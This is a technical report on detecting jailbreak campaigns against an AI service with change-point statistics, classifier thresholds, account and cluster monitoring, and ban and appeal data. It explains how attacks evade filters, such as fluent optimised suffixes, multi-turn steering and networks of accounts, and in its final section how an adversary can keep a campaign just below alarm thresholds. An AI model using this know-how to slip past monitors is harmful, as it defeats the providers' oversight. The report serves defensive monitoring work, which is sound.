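If alarms far exceed the budget, reviewers may stop reading them. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, describe this happening at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors public health data. Its statistical methods produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When a set of alerts was uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly chosen. They later abandoned the alerts and went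 back to browsing the data by intuition, for example by following up things they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

### What an average of one year allows

A chart with an ARL of one year can still raise a false alarm in its first month. Xie and Siegmund show in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution for the detectors they study. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives the same result for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. The chance of a false alarm within t days is then about

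1 − e^(−t/γ).

When γ is one year, the probability of a false alarm is about 8% in the first 30 days, as with e-detectors, and 63% in the first year. Half of such charts raise their first false alarm within about eight months.

The weekly budget is also an average. If the 500 streams are independent and produce one false alarm a week on average, 37% of weeks have none and 26% have two or more. In about 14 weeks of the year, a team with exactly 20 hours to spare each week would therefore get more false alarms than it can investigate.

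A news story or an exam period can affect dozens of streams on the same day, so real streams are not independent. This dependence makes false alarms arrive in bunches, but it doesn't change their average number if each chart really has the intended ARL. The provider can save time by investigating alarms with the same estimated starting date together.

The exponential distribution also makes it easier to set a threshold for an ARL of 9.6 years, which is far longer than any provider's records. Xie and Siegmund sometimes ran their simulations only until 5% or 10% of runs had produced a false alarm, and calculated the ARL from that. With an ARL of 9.6 years, 5% of runs will have produced a false alarm after about six months. The provider can therefore generate thousands of artificial half-years from past traffic and raise the threshold until only one in 20 contains a false alarm. The result still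 depends on how well a short history represents rare swings in traffic.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A fixed weekly limit on false alarms may be too strict during a busy period. If ten streams are in the middle of real campaigns, one false alarm on top of those adds little to the team's work. A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) instead permits more false alarms when there are more real detections. The FDR is the expected proportion of false alarms among the streams a method reports as changed, counting the proportion as zero if it reports none.

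Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a monitor with a finite ARL can't keep the FDR below 100% in every situation. Even if no stream ever changes, such a monitor eventually raises an alarm, and a longer ARL only delays it. If a provider waits for that alarm and then acts, every change reported at that point is false.

Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent waiting. They divide the error by the expected monitoring time and call the worst case "error over patience":

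EOP = the largest value of (error at time τ) / E[τ],

over all possible change points and all rules τ for deciding when to report. If the EOP for false discoveries is at most α, a provider that reports within B days has an FDR of at most αB.

To achieve this, the provider runs an e-detector, such as the Shiryaev–Roberts total, on each stream and sorts the K totals from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th total is at least

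K / (α·r)

and reports the top r streams. This rule, called e-d-BH, adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the FDR in ordinary statistics. When many streams show strong evidence at once, the threshold falls for all of them.

On the imaginary service, keeping the FDR at or below 10% in any report within 28 days requires an α of 0.1/28. A single changed stream must then reach 140,000, or 11.8 units of evidence, compared with 8.2 under a budget of one false alarm a week. If ten streams qualify together, each needs 14,000, or 9.5 units. FDR control can therefore be stricter than the weekly budget. For a campaign confined to one stream, collecting the additional 3.7 units would take nearly a day with a D of 3.95 and 12 days with a D of 0.30.

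Dandapanthula and Ramdas also analyse a simpler rule, e-d-Bonferroni, which gives every stream the same threshold of K/β. With β at one false alarm a week, the threshold is 3,500 days, or 9.6 years, as before. They prove that the expected number of false alarms in a report is at most β times the expected monitoring time. The streams may depend on each other, but each stream's evidence must remain valid when the provider can see all the others.

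*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents SHEREF, which suits a provider that reports on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday. SHEREF divides each stream's Shiryaev–Roberts total by the number of days so far, then applies the same sorting rule. This keeps the FDR below the target on every date fixed in advance. The provider can also add and remove streams as products launch and customers leave. However, the undivided total needed for an alarm rises every day, so the method becomes less sensitive the longer it runs.

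The next table shows results from Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations with 100 streams. The changes began at step 101 and shifted the average by half a standard deviation.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps without changes | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no adjustment for the number of streams | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
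| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

e-d-BH identified the changes sooner than e-d-Bonferroni with the same chance of a false alarm when nothing had changed, and its advantage grew with the number of changed streams. SHEREF was faster still, but its guarantee doesn't cover a provider that acts on the first alarm. The difference can be large. An older method that held the FDR to 5% at each fixed time produced a false first report in 90.6% of runs without changes.

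### Pooling evidence from the affected streams

If the provider first wants to know whether anything has changed at all, it can combine the evidence from all streams into one number. Simply adding it up works badly when a campaign affects only a few streams, because the sum also includes the noise from all the others. Xie and Siegmund instead assume that a change affects a fraction p₀ of the streams, and calculate

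the sum over all streams of ln(1 − p₀ + p₀·e^ℓ),

where ℓ is the evidence for a change in one stream, with negative values counted as zero. With p₀ at 10%, a stream with one unit of evidence adds only 0.16 to the sum, while a stream with five units adds 2.8. The formula thus suppresses weak evidence, which is mostly noise, and keeps most of the strong evidence.

*Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) refined this score and compared it with other methods. The table shows average delays with 100 streams, an ARL of about 5,000 steps and a shift of one standard deviation.

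| Streams that change | Strongest single stream | Sum of all CUSUMs | Chan's pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The pooled score loses very little when only one stream changes and is much faster when several do. Chan's theory suggests that the delay falls roughly in proportion to the number of affected streams until that number reaches about ln γ. For an ARL of one year measured in days, that is about six streams, after which each additional stream still shortens the delay, but by less.

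Xie and Siegmund note that an advantage of a plain sum of CUSUMs is that it doesn't assume all streams change at the same time. A jailbreak that spreads from one region to another would change the streams at different times.

A pooled alarm doesn't identify the affected streams, so investigators still need the separate charts to find them. The pooling methods also assume that streams vary independently. If flags rise by 5% across 500 streams that each average ten flags a day, each stream gains only half a flag a day, but the total rises by 250, which a pooled detector could mistake for a widespread campaign. The provider has to remove these shared swings from the data first, which risks also removing a campaign that affects every stream.

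### A cheap check before a human one

Another way to stay within the budget is to let the charts raise more alarms than people can investigate and have software dismiss most of them. Suppose a campaign raises one stream from 10 to 15 flags a day. With an ARL of one year, CUSUM detects the change after five or six days and about 80 flags. If the extra flags are correct, nearly 30 of the 80 are real jailbreak attempts, compared with one or two in a false alarm. A language model can read 80 exchanges in minutes and easily tell a campaign from a false alarm if its labels are reasonably accurate.

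If this check dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, charts with a one-year ARL leave about one a week to investigate instead of 9.6. The provider then stays within its budget without raising every stream's ARL to 9.6 years, and detects this campaign about two days sooner. But a model that reads the flags may make the same mistakes as the classifier that produced them, especially with a new jailbreak method, so the provider should have people investigate a random sample of the dismissed alarms, perhaps one in 20.

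Computer security teams depend on this kind of filtering. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A filter that hides such alerts can save a lot of work, but it can also hide an attacker whose activity looks the same.

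Delphi replaced its alerts with a ranking. Its software scores up to 5 million data points a day by how far they depart from expectation, and reviewers work down the list until the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, Joshi and colleagues found a 54-fold improvement in reviewers' speed over the earlier system. Reviewers using that system had mostly gone back to searching by hand, so a provider with well-set charts should expect a smaller gain. Reviewers can stop whenever their time runs out, but the ranking doesn't show how many items near the top are false alarms.

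The approaches give different guarantees, and a provider can combine several of them.

| Approach | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate charts with a longer ARL | Average number of false alarms a week | Share of alarms that are false |
| e-d-BH | Expected share of false alarms in a report at any time, in proportion to the expected wait | Number of false alarms |
| SHEREF | Expected share of false alarms on each date fixed in advance | Errors when the provider acts on the first alarm |
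| Pooled score | How often the whole system raises a false alarm | Which streams have changed |
| Automated check, then people | Reviewers' workload, if the check's error rate stays as measured | Campaigns that the check dismisses |

For the hypothetical service, separate charts with an automated check are probably the best start, because staff can explain every alarm and measure each step. Adding a pooled score would help detect campaigns spread over several streams. FDR control becomes more attractive if many streams often change at once.

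### Thresholds that come with a classifier

Every chart depends on a second threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an exchange. Many providers buy or download a classifier and keep its default threshold. Punjabi tested such defaults in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The audit treats each flag as a statistical test's rejection of the assumption that the prompt is harmless. A proper test would wrongly reject that assumption at a known rate.

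Punjabi audited five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) by having them score paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The benchmarks consist of prompts that look harmful, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, but the wide range shows that default thresholds don't correspond to any common standard.

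Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases. This cut the false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but detection of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench dropped from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%. The other four classifiers detected only 10% to 14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as often as harmless ones. Much of their earlier detection had come from flagging anything that looked suspicious.

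A threshold can also become too strict when the traffic changes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) used 500 safe prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate was 1.2% on similar prompts but 0.2% on a different collection. The detector caught 3% of harmful prompts on that second collection, but would have caught 25% with a threshold chosen for it.

The provider therefore has to set the threshold on its own traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detector thresholds set on curated prompts with thresholds set on prompts from real users. The curated set has 200 prompts, so a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends on about two of them. A provider aiming for 0.05% needs a far larger sample, which it can take from its logs if it accepts that a few of the exchanges are misuse.

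*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) recommends fixing a false positive budget for judging individual conversations, then choosing the monitor and threshold that catch the most misuse within it. The paper's budget was 10% of benign conversations, which is practical for comparing monitors but would give the imaginary service a million false positives a day.

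The classifier's threshold should be set differently for rate monitoring than for blocking. If the classifier catches a share s of attempts and wrongly flags a share f of innocent exchanges, the evidence per day is roughly proportional to s²/f, as long as chance causes most of the variation in daily flags. A threshold that catches 90% of attempts with 0.05% false positives gives a ratio of 1,620. A stricter one that catches 60% with 0.01% false positives gives 3,600, so it would detect the same campaign in less than half the time despite missing more attempts. The provider can use the stricter threshold for the chart and the looser one for blocking.

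### What wrong action costs

The budget so far counts only reviewers' time. If the provider responds to alarms by banning accounts, false alarms also affect customers. The best public figures on this are in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), which publishes the number of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
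|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. In early 2026 Anthropic overturned about 230 bans a day, or 0.37% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because about 96% of banned users didn't appeal. It is probably below the 10.6% success rate of appeals, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Some successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

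The ban counts don't show that misuse of Claude rose eightfold, because the stated grounds for a ban changed during the series. In February 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only violations of its Usage Policy, and it did the same that August. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products. None of the updates breaks the bans down by reason, so a jailbreaker and a harmless user in an unsupported country count the same.

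The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who evade the regional restrictions with networks of fraudulent accounts and replace banned accounts with new ones. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. If Anthropic bans such accounts faster, the total can rise even though the same few operators are running them.

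Enforcement effort changes too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. With that much rule-breaking use, the number of bans depends heavily on how strictly the company enforces its rules. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so outsiders can't calculate a ban rate.

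Other providers' figures have similar problems. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that changes to products, policies or measurement methods may affect its figures. The report also counts several actions on one piece of content separately and records warnings as suspensions.

A provider can avoid some of this confusion in its own records by storing the reason for each ban, the classifier version and the alarm that led to it. It could then calculate how often appeals succeed for each type of alarm, and require more evidence for bans based on the types where appeals succeed most often.

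## Where to run the detector: prompt, conversation, account or whole traffic

The charts so far have counted flags per day, but CUSUM works on any series of scores that arrive in order. A provider can run it over the tokens of one prompt, the turns of one conversation, the requests of one account or the traffic of the whole service. This choice determines what the change point means, such as where an attack begins in a prompt or the day a campaign begins in the whole traffic.

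Error rates are also measured differently for the smaller units. A detector that restarts with every prompt has a false positive rate per prompt instead of an average run length, and the imaginary service would run it 10 million times a day. It makes sense to treat its alarms as flags and track their count on a chart.

### Prompt

Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by a suffix that a program has optimised to stop the model from refusing. Many early suffixes were gibberish, so filters could catch them by their high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns low probabilities to their words. Newer programs write suffixes that read like ordinary prose, so perplexity no longer separates them from innocent prompts.

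Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked instead for a lasting change in entropy partway through a prompt. At every position, the model gives each possible next token a probability p. The entropy is

H = −Σ p·ln p,

summed over all possible tokens. It is low when one continuation is much likelier than the rest and high when many are about equally likely.

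The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. The detector takes the median entropy of those instructions and a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. It then converts the entropy at each of the user's tokens into a score Z, the number of standard deviations above that median, and runs a CUSUM:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + Z − k).

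The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, and the last point where W was zero estimates where the suffix starts. The constant k serves as the allowance and was zero in the main experiments. If a suffix raises entropy by an average of half a standard deviation, 20 tokens add 10 units to the sum, even if no single token looks unusual.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six open-weight models, each with 1,012 attacks from five suffix-writing methods and 1,012 innocent prompts. They chose innocent prompts with about the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks, so a filter on the whole prompt's perplexity did no better than guessing. A filter that looks for the most surprising short stretch of text was a stronger comparison. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.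 CUSUM scored 0.77 to 0.85, and the best version of the short-stretch filter scored 0.74 to 0.83. CUSUM's lead ranged from 0.08 on one model to almost zero on another.

Most of the improvement came from adding up evidence rather than from using entropy. On one Llama 2 model, replacing the single highest entropy with a CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82. The same replacement raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87 when the researchers used the improbability of each token, which perplexity measures, instead of entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

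On that model, 80% of the prompts that set off the CUSUM were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20% were innocent. Combined with the F1 score, this implies that the detector flagged about a fifth of all innocent prompts. At the same rate, the imaginary service would have 2 million false alarms a day, though ordinary prompts are probably easier to classify than ones chosen to resemble attacks.

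A detector like this is more practical as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which of 17,297 prompts to send to Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt. Depending on the version of Llama Guard, they could skip 34% or 42% of the calls without lowering F1. About 4% of those prompts were attacks, a far higher share than most providers would see.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider has for its own models. It also has no optimality guarantee, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend on each other. Its main limit is that it looks for suffixes, and many jailbreaks that people copy from each other are in ordinary language and have none. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts with six models, and it flagged none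 of them at any of five thresholds. The entropy detector has been tested only on suffixes and may do no better on such prompts.

A prompt-level alarm doesn't show whether other users are sending the same adversarial suffix. But CUSUM estimates where the suffix begins, so the provider can extract it and search for it in other accounts' traffic.

### Conversation

When running the detector on a conversation, the provider looks for the turn at which a user starts steering the model towards harmful help. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tries to raise the alarm before the model complies.

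After each message from the user, SafeDream takes the internal activations of a language model that has read the conversation so far. It reduces them to 69 numbers and converts those into a risk score r between 0 and 1. The CUSUM adds up the log-odds of these scores:

G(now) = max(0, G(before) + ln(r/(1 − r)) − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in innocent conversations. If G is high but still below the threshold, a small prediction model simulates eight continuations in which the user is attacking and eight in which the user is innocent, each three turns long. SafeDream raises an early alarm if the simulated attacks push the sum much higher than the innocent continuations do.

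Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of jailbreak conversations. Its alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful answer, with false positives in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five guardrail classifiers that judged each turn separately raised alarms after the first harmful answer on average, with false positive rates of 11.5% to 23.8%.

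The next table shows what happened on the largest collection when the researchers removed parts of the system.

| Version | Average warning | Jailbreaks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 1.11 turns | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 turns | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 0.53 turns | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Simulated attacks only, no innocent continuations | 1.01 turns | 86.2% | 25.6% |

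CUSUM made the detector slower and caused it to miss more attacks, but removed over 40% of the false positives. The early warning came mostly from the simulated continuations. This is to be expected, because the conversations in this collection average only about five turns, so waiting for several pieces of evidence uses up much of the time available.

GPT-4o wrote the innocent conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers replaced any in which one of three classifiers flagged a turn. Matching the topics makes the test harder because the detector can't identify attacks by subject alone, but replacing the flagged conversations makes it easier, since classifiers would flag some real innocent conversations.

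Conversation monitoring performed much worse in an audit that Pratap and colleagues published in August 2026. Across 6,000 conversations, a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm for 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the conversations that did not end in one. Conversations with an alarm were therefore slightly less likely to end in a successful jailbreak than those without an alarm.

CUSUM relies on scores averaging more than zero once an attack begins, but in the audit they didn't. The individual messages of an attack scored about the same as innocent ones, because the harm came from the messages in combination. As a result, the sum kept returning to zero. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because it would have made alarms more common for both attacks and innocent traffic. The optimality proof for CUSUM is correct, but it doesn't apply to scores like these.

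The audit tested the researchers' own CUSUM version of a monitor that others had proposed. It did not test SafeDream. Half of the scores came from a keyword search, which is easy to defeat by rewording, and half came from a language model, but the published totals combine the two. Each conversation had only four turns. Conversations without a successful jailbreak can include failed attempts, which a provider would want to detect, so the 15% is not a false alarm rate for ordinary users.

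SafeDream avoids part of the problem by scoring the whole conversation so far at every turn, so its scores can reflect how the messages fit together. But the researchers trained and tested it on attacks from the same collections. The monitor in the audit had stopped 93% of attacks on its designers' own benchmark. A provider should expect a similar risk with any detector that has been tested only on attacks like those it was built for.

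A conversation-level monitor can't connect two conversations, even when the same person starts both. Within a single conversation, CUSUM also helps little against a jailbreak that works in one message, because there is only one score to add.

### Account

At the account level, the provider looks for a user whose requests form a harmful pattern over days or weeks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of tests in which a defence may use each user's past requests.

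The simplest defence gives a classifier a window of the user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when half the requests were harmful, but poorly when harmful requests were rare, because innocent ones soon pushed them out of the window. Brown and colleagues replaced the window with a buffer that keeps the 30 requests with the highest harm scores from the user's whole history. With each new request, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful.

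The researchers measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful user above an innocent one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. With a version of Llama Guard that they had trained on similar attacks, the buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79. With the larger Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, apparently because the larger model made better use of the extra context. False positives still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

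The simulated users sent between 10 and 400 requests each, but a fixed-size buffer would be harder to use on large business accounts. At the imaginary service's false positive rate of about 0.05%, an innocent account that sends 100,000 requests a day would collect about 50 mistaken flags, filling the buffer before the first day was over. The provider would have to judge such an account by its flag rate instead.

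The buffer also doesn't look for a change, since it ignores the order of the requests. A provider that wants to know when an account began to misbehave can give each account its own CUSUM. Suppose an account sends 20 requests a day and so gets a mistaken flag about once in 100 days. If it starts to get one flag a day, each day adds

ln 100 − 0.99 ≈ 3.6

units of evidence. With a million such accounts sharing a budget of one false alarm a week, the threshold is about 15.8 units, and the alarm goes off on the fifth day. Because an innocent user's flags often come in bursts, it is safer to count days with at least one flag than to count flags. Security testers and toxicologists would still need higher baselines than other users.

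Account-level detection depends on a stable identity. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account, but acknowledge that a determined user could switch between several. They point out that switching takes money and effort and may itself look unusual, and suggest that providers could require stronger proof of identity or payment, as banks do. They also note that Anthropic has disrupted at least one serious operation by banning the accounts involved, so account monitoring is useful even without perfect identification.

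The Moonshot operation's thousands of accounts averaged only about 56 requests each, which leaves an account-level detector little history to judge. A reseller's account can have plenty of history, but it mixes many customers' requests, so it doesn't describe any one of them.

### Whole traffic

A chart of all the classifier's flags needs no information about who sent the prompts, so it can detect a campaign spread across thousands of accounts, but it can't detect one that the classifier misses. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a way to monitor traffic without relying on a classifier's definition of harm.

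A two-sample test estimates whether two collections of data could have come from the same distribution. Here, one collection is a reference set of attack-free traffic and the other is a batch of new prompts. The test compares the model's hidden states, which are its internal activations as it processes each prompt. The test is adaptive, meaning that it learns which features of the hidden states differ most, and it is calibrated so that its false alarm rate is known.

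On a public collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also revealed two groups of jailbreaks with almost unrelated activation patterns, one made up of prompts that wrap a request in an elaborate framework and the other of direct requests. A detector that looked for only one of these patterns would probably miss most of the other group, which is a good reason to learn the test's features from the data.

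Dilution by benign traffic is the main difficulty. Suppose that a share ε of a batch of n prompts are attacks, and that attacks score δ standard deviations higher than other prompts on some feature. The attacks raise the batch's average by ε·δ, while chance alone moves the average by about 1/√n. The size of the signal, measured in standard deviations of the average, is therefore

ε·δ·√n.

If benign traffic is ten times as large, the batch must be 100 times as large to keep the signal equally strong, and collecting it takes ten times as long. If δ is 3, a signal of three standard deviations requires about 1/ε² prompts. The table applies this estimate to a campaign of 200 exchanges a day on the imaginary service, assuming all 200 pass each filter.

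| Traffic in the test | Campaign's share | Prompts needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1 in 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 250 days |
| Exchanges that the first-stage probe escalates | 1 in 2,750 | 7.6 million | 14 days |
| Exchanges that the full classifier flags | 1 in 26 | 680 | 3 hours |

The first row's estimate of 250 days is too optimistic, because the campaign would move the average by 0.00006 standard deviations and almost any ordinary change in what people ask would move it more. The last row is optimistic too, because most flagged exchanges already look somewhat like attacks. If δ were 1 among the flagged exchanges, the test would need nine times as many of them, or a little over a day's worth.

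Testing only flagged exchanges, though, makes the test depend on the classifier again. A test of the whole traffic is therefore most useful against very large operations that the classifier doesn't recognise. An operation the size of Alibaba's would make up almost a quarter of the imaginary service's traffic. Even if its requests differed from ordinary ones by only 0.3 standard deviations, fewer than 2,000 exchanges would give the same signal. A provider could also test the escalated exchanges, as a compromise between dilution and missed attacks.

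Like any baseline, the reference set may contain an unnoticed campaign. Hidden states also can't be compared between models, so each release requires a new reference set unless the provider keeps an older model running just for this measurement.

### Clusters of similar prompts

Clustering is another way to reduce dilution. The provider converts each flagged prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, clusters prompts whose numbers are close together, and counts each cluster separately. Copies of a jailbreak resemble each other, so many of them should fall into the same cluster even when splitting the traffic by region or product does not concentrate them.

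Suppose the imaginary service's 5,000 daily flags fall into 2,500 clusters with an average of two each, and a campaign adds 20 flags a day to one of them. As with the 500 streams by topic, region and product, a campaign this small hardly shows in the total, which provides only 0.04 units of evidence a day. The cluster goes from two flags to 22, and the evidence from one such day is

22·ln(22/2) − 20 ≈ 32.8

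units. This is about 800 times as much as the total provides, and far above the 9.8 units that each cluster would need if all 2,500 shared a budget of one false alarm a week. The campaign is the same size in both series, but in the cluster it has almost no innocent flags to compete with.

Tracking prompt counts by cluster works only if the clusters stay the same. If the provider reclusters the prompts every day, a cluster may split or merge with another, and its counts can't be compared across days. Assigning new prompts to fixed clusters avoids this, but a new jailbreak may not belong in any of them. The provider could chart the number of prompts far from every cluster and form new clusters from those prompts once a week.

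Many sudden clusters will be harmless. They can appear when students receive the same assignment, a template goes viral, or a company tests the model with thousands of similar questions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a detector for accounts that work together to copy a model. Because it detects coordination, which is not proof of misuse, it also flagged accounts that were running harmless evaluations of the model, 97% of the time with ten accounts and 42% of the time with three.

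Counting the different accounts that contribute to a cluster helps show whether a method is spreading or one user keeps trying it. The pooled monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* uses this distinction. Once a request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious transcripts. The model is instructed to treat the same behaviour in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to block requests merely because they mention software vulnerabilities.

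Anthropic has used clustering on real traffic since 2024. Its tool Clio, renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title for analysts to read. The paper *Clio* (2024) describes three cases of coordinated abuse. In the first, many automated accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. In the second, which is close to a jailbreak campaign, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, accounts resold access to Claude.

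According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, no single conversation in the search engine case broke the company's rules, so the pattern was visible only across accounts. Several of the operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

Clio can also show where a classifier misses concerning conversations. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two correlated fairly well overall (0.71). But in one cluster of unrestricted fictional role-play, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. They also often missed explicit content when the user had asked for a translation. A provider could use such comparisons to find the clusters where a low flag count is least reliable.

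Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, 10 million conversations would have cost about $4,900, and a day's flagged conversations only a few dollars. However, Clio can't find rare behaviour, because a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a cluster. According to the paper, finding no suspicious cluster therefore doesn't prove that there was no misuse. Anthropic also has people investigate a cluster before acting on it, because some of the account holders may be innocent.

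### How much of the evidence comes from real traffic

Almost all the detection rates for these four units come from benchmarks or simulations. The prompt and conversation detectors were tested on collected attacks and on innocent text that was either selected or artificial. Brown and colleagues built their users from test questions, and the attacks in the pooled monitor's test were planted. Clio's cases are real, but they are examples of successful detection, so they don't show how many campaigns it missed.

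False positive rates transfer especially badly from one set of prompts to another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with a threshold set to block about 1% of general prompts blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that an entropy-based detector separated attacks clearly from ordinary chat, but much less clearly from harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. A provider whose customers include hospitals will therefore get a different false positive rate from one whose customers mostly write code.

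The most useful figures for a traffic-level detector would be its detection delay and its false alarm rate on a live service. Anthropic has published the share of live queries that its classifiers flag, but that is an error rate for individual exchanges. Clio is the best-documented traffic-level system that a provider runs, but Brown and colleagues note that it was published without a quantitative evaluation of how well it finds coordinated abuse. The announcement dates the search engine case to late September 2024 but does not say when the accounts started, so the detection delay is unknown even for that case.

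Given this evidence, a provider should probably begin by monitoring the total number of flags and a set of fixed clusters, since both use data it already collects and it can measure their false alarms by replaying old traffic. The next step is to add account histories, starting with the accounts in any cluster that has raised an alarm. Prompt and conversation detectors are worth adding if they catch attacks that the existing classifier misses, which the provider can test by running them for a few weeks before acting on their flags.

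## Adversaries who change slowly to stay below the threshold

The detection delays given so far assume that the campaign's organiser ignores the monitor. An organiser who knows that the provider runs a chart might keep the campaign small so that it lasts longer, or raise the volume so gradually that a self-adjusting baseline rises with it. The provider can't prevent either, but it can calculate how much would get through before an alarm and which of its own choices increase that amount.

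### A campaign sized to the false alarm rate

Lorden's result that detection delay grows like ln γ, where γ is the mean time between false alarms, assumes that the size of a campaign doesn't depend on γ. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) dropped that assumption in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. Their adversary knows γ and chooses a steady shift that gets smaller as γ gets larger. They call the adversary covert if the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ, which means a real alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one.

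They treat the monitored series as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, because CUSUM then has exact formulas. If the campaign raises the average by μ standard deviations a day and the threshold is h,

γ = (2/μ²)·(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)·(e^(−h) + h − 1).

When μ is fixed and γ is large, e^h dominates the first bracket, so the threshold h is close to ln(γμ²/2) and the delay grows like ln γ, as Lorden found. When μ shrinks fast enough, h shrinks too, both brackets approach h²/2, and the delay approaches γ.

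A tiny shift does little harm per day, however, so Ramtin and colleagues multiply the shift by the delay to get the total damage. To find the worst case, write the shift as μ = c/√γ. The first formula becomes

e^h − h − 1 = c²/2,

so h depends only on c. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that the delay, as a fraction of γ, also depends only on c. If that fraction is R(c), then

damage = μ · delay = (c/√γ) · γ · R(c) = c · R(c) · √γ.

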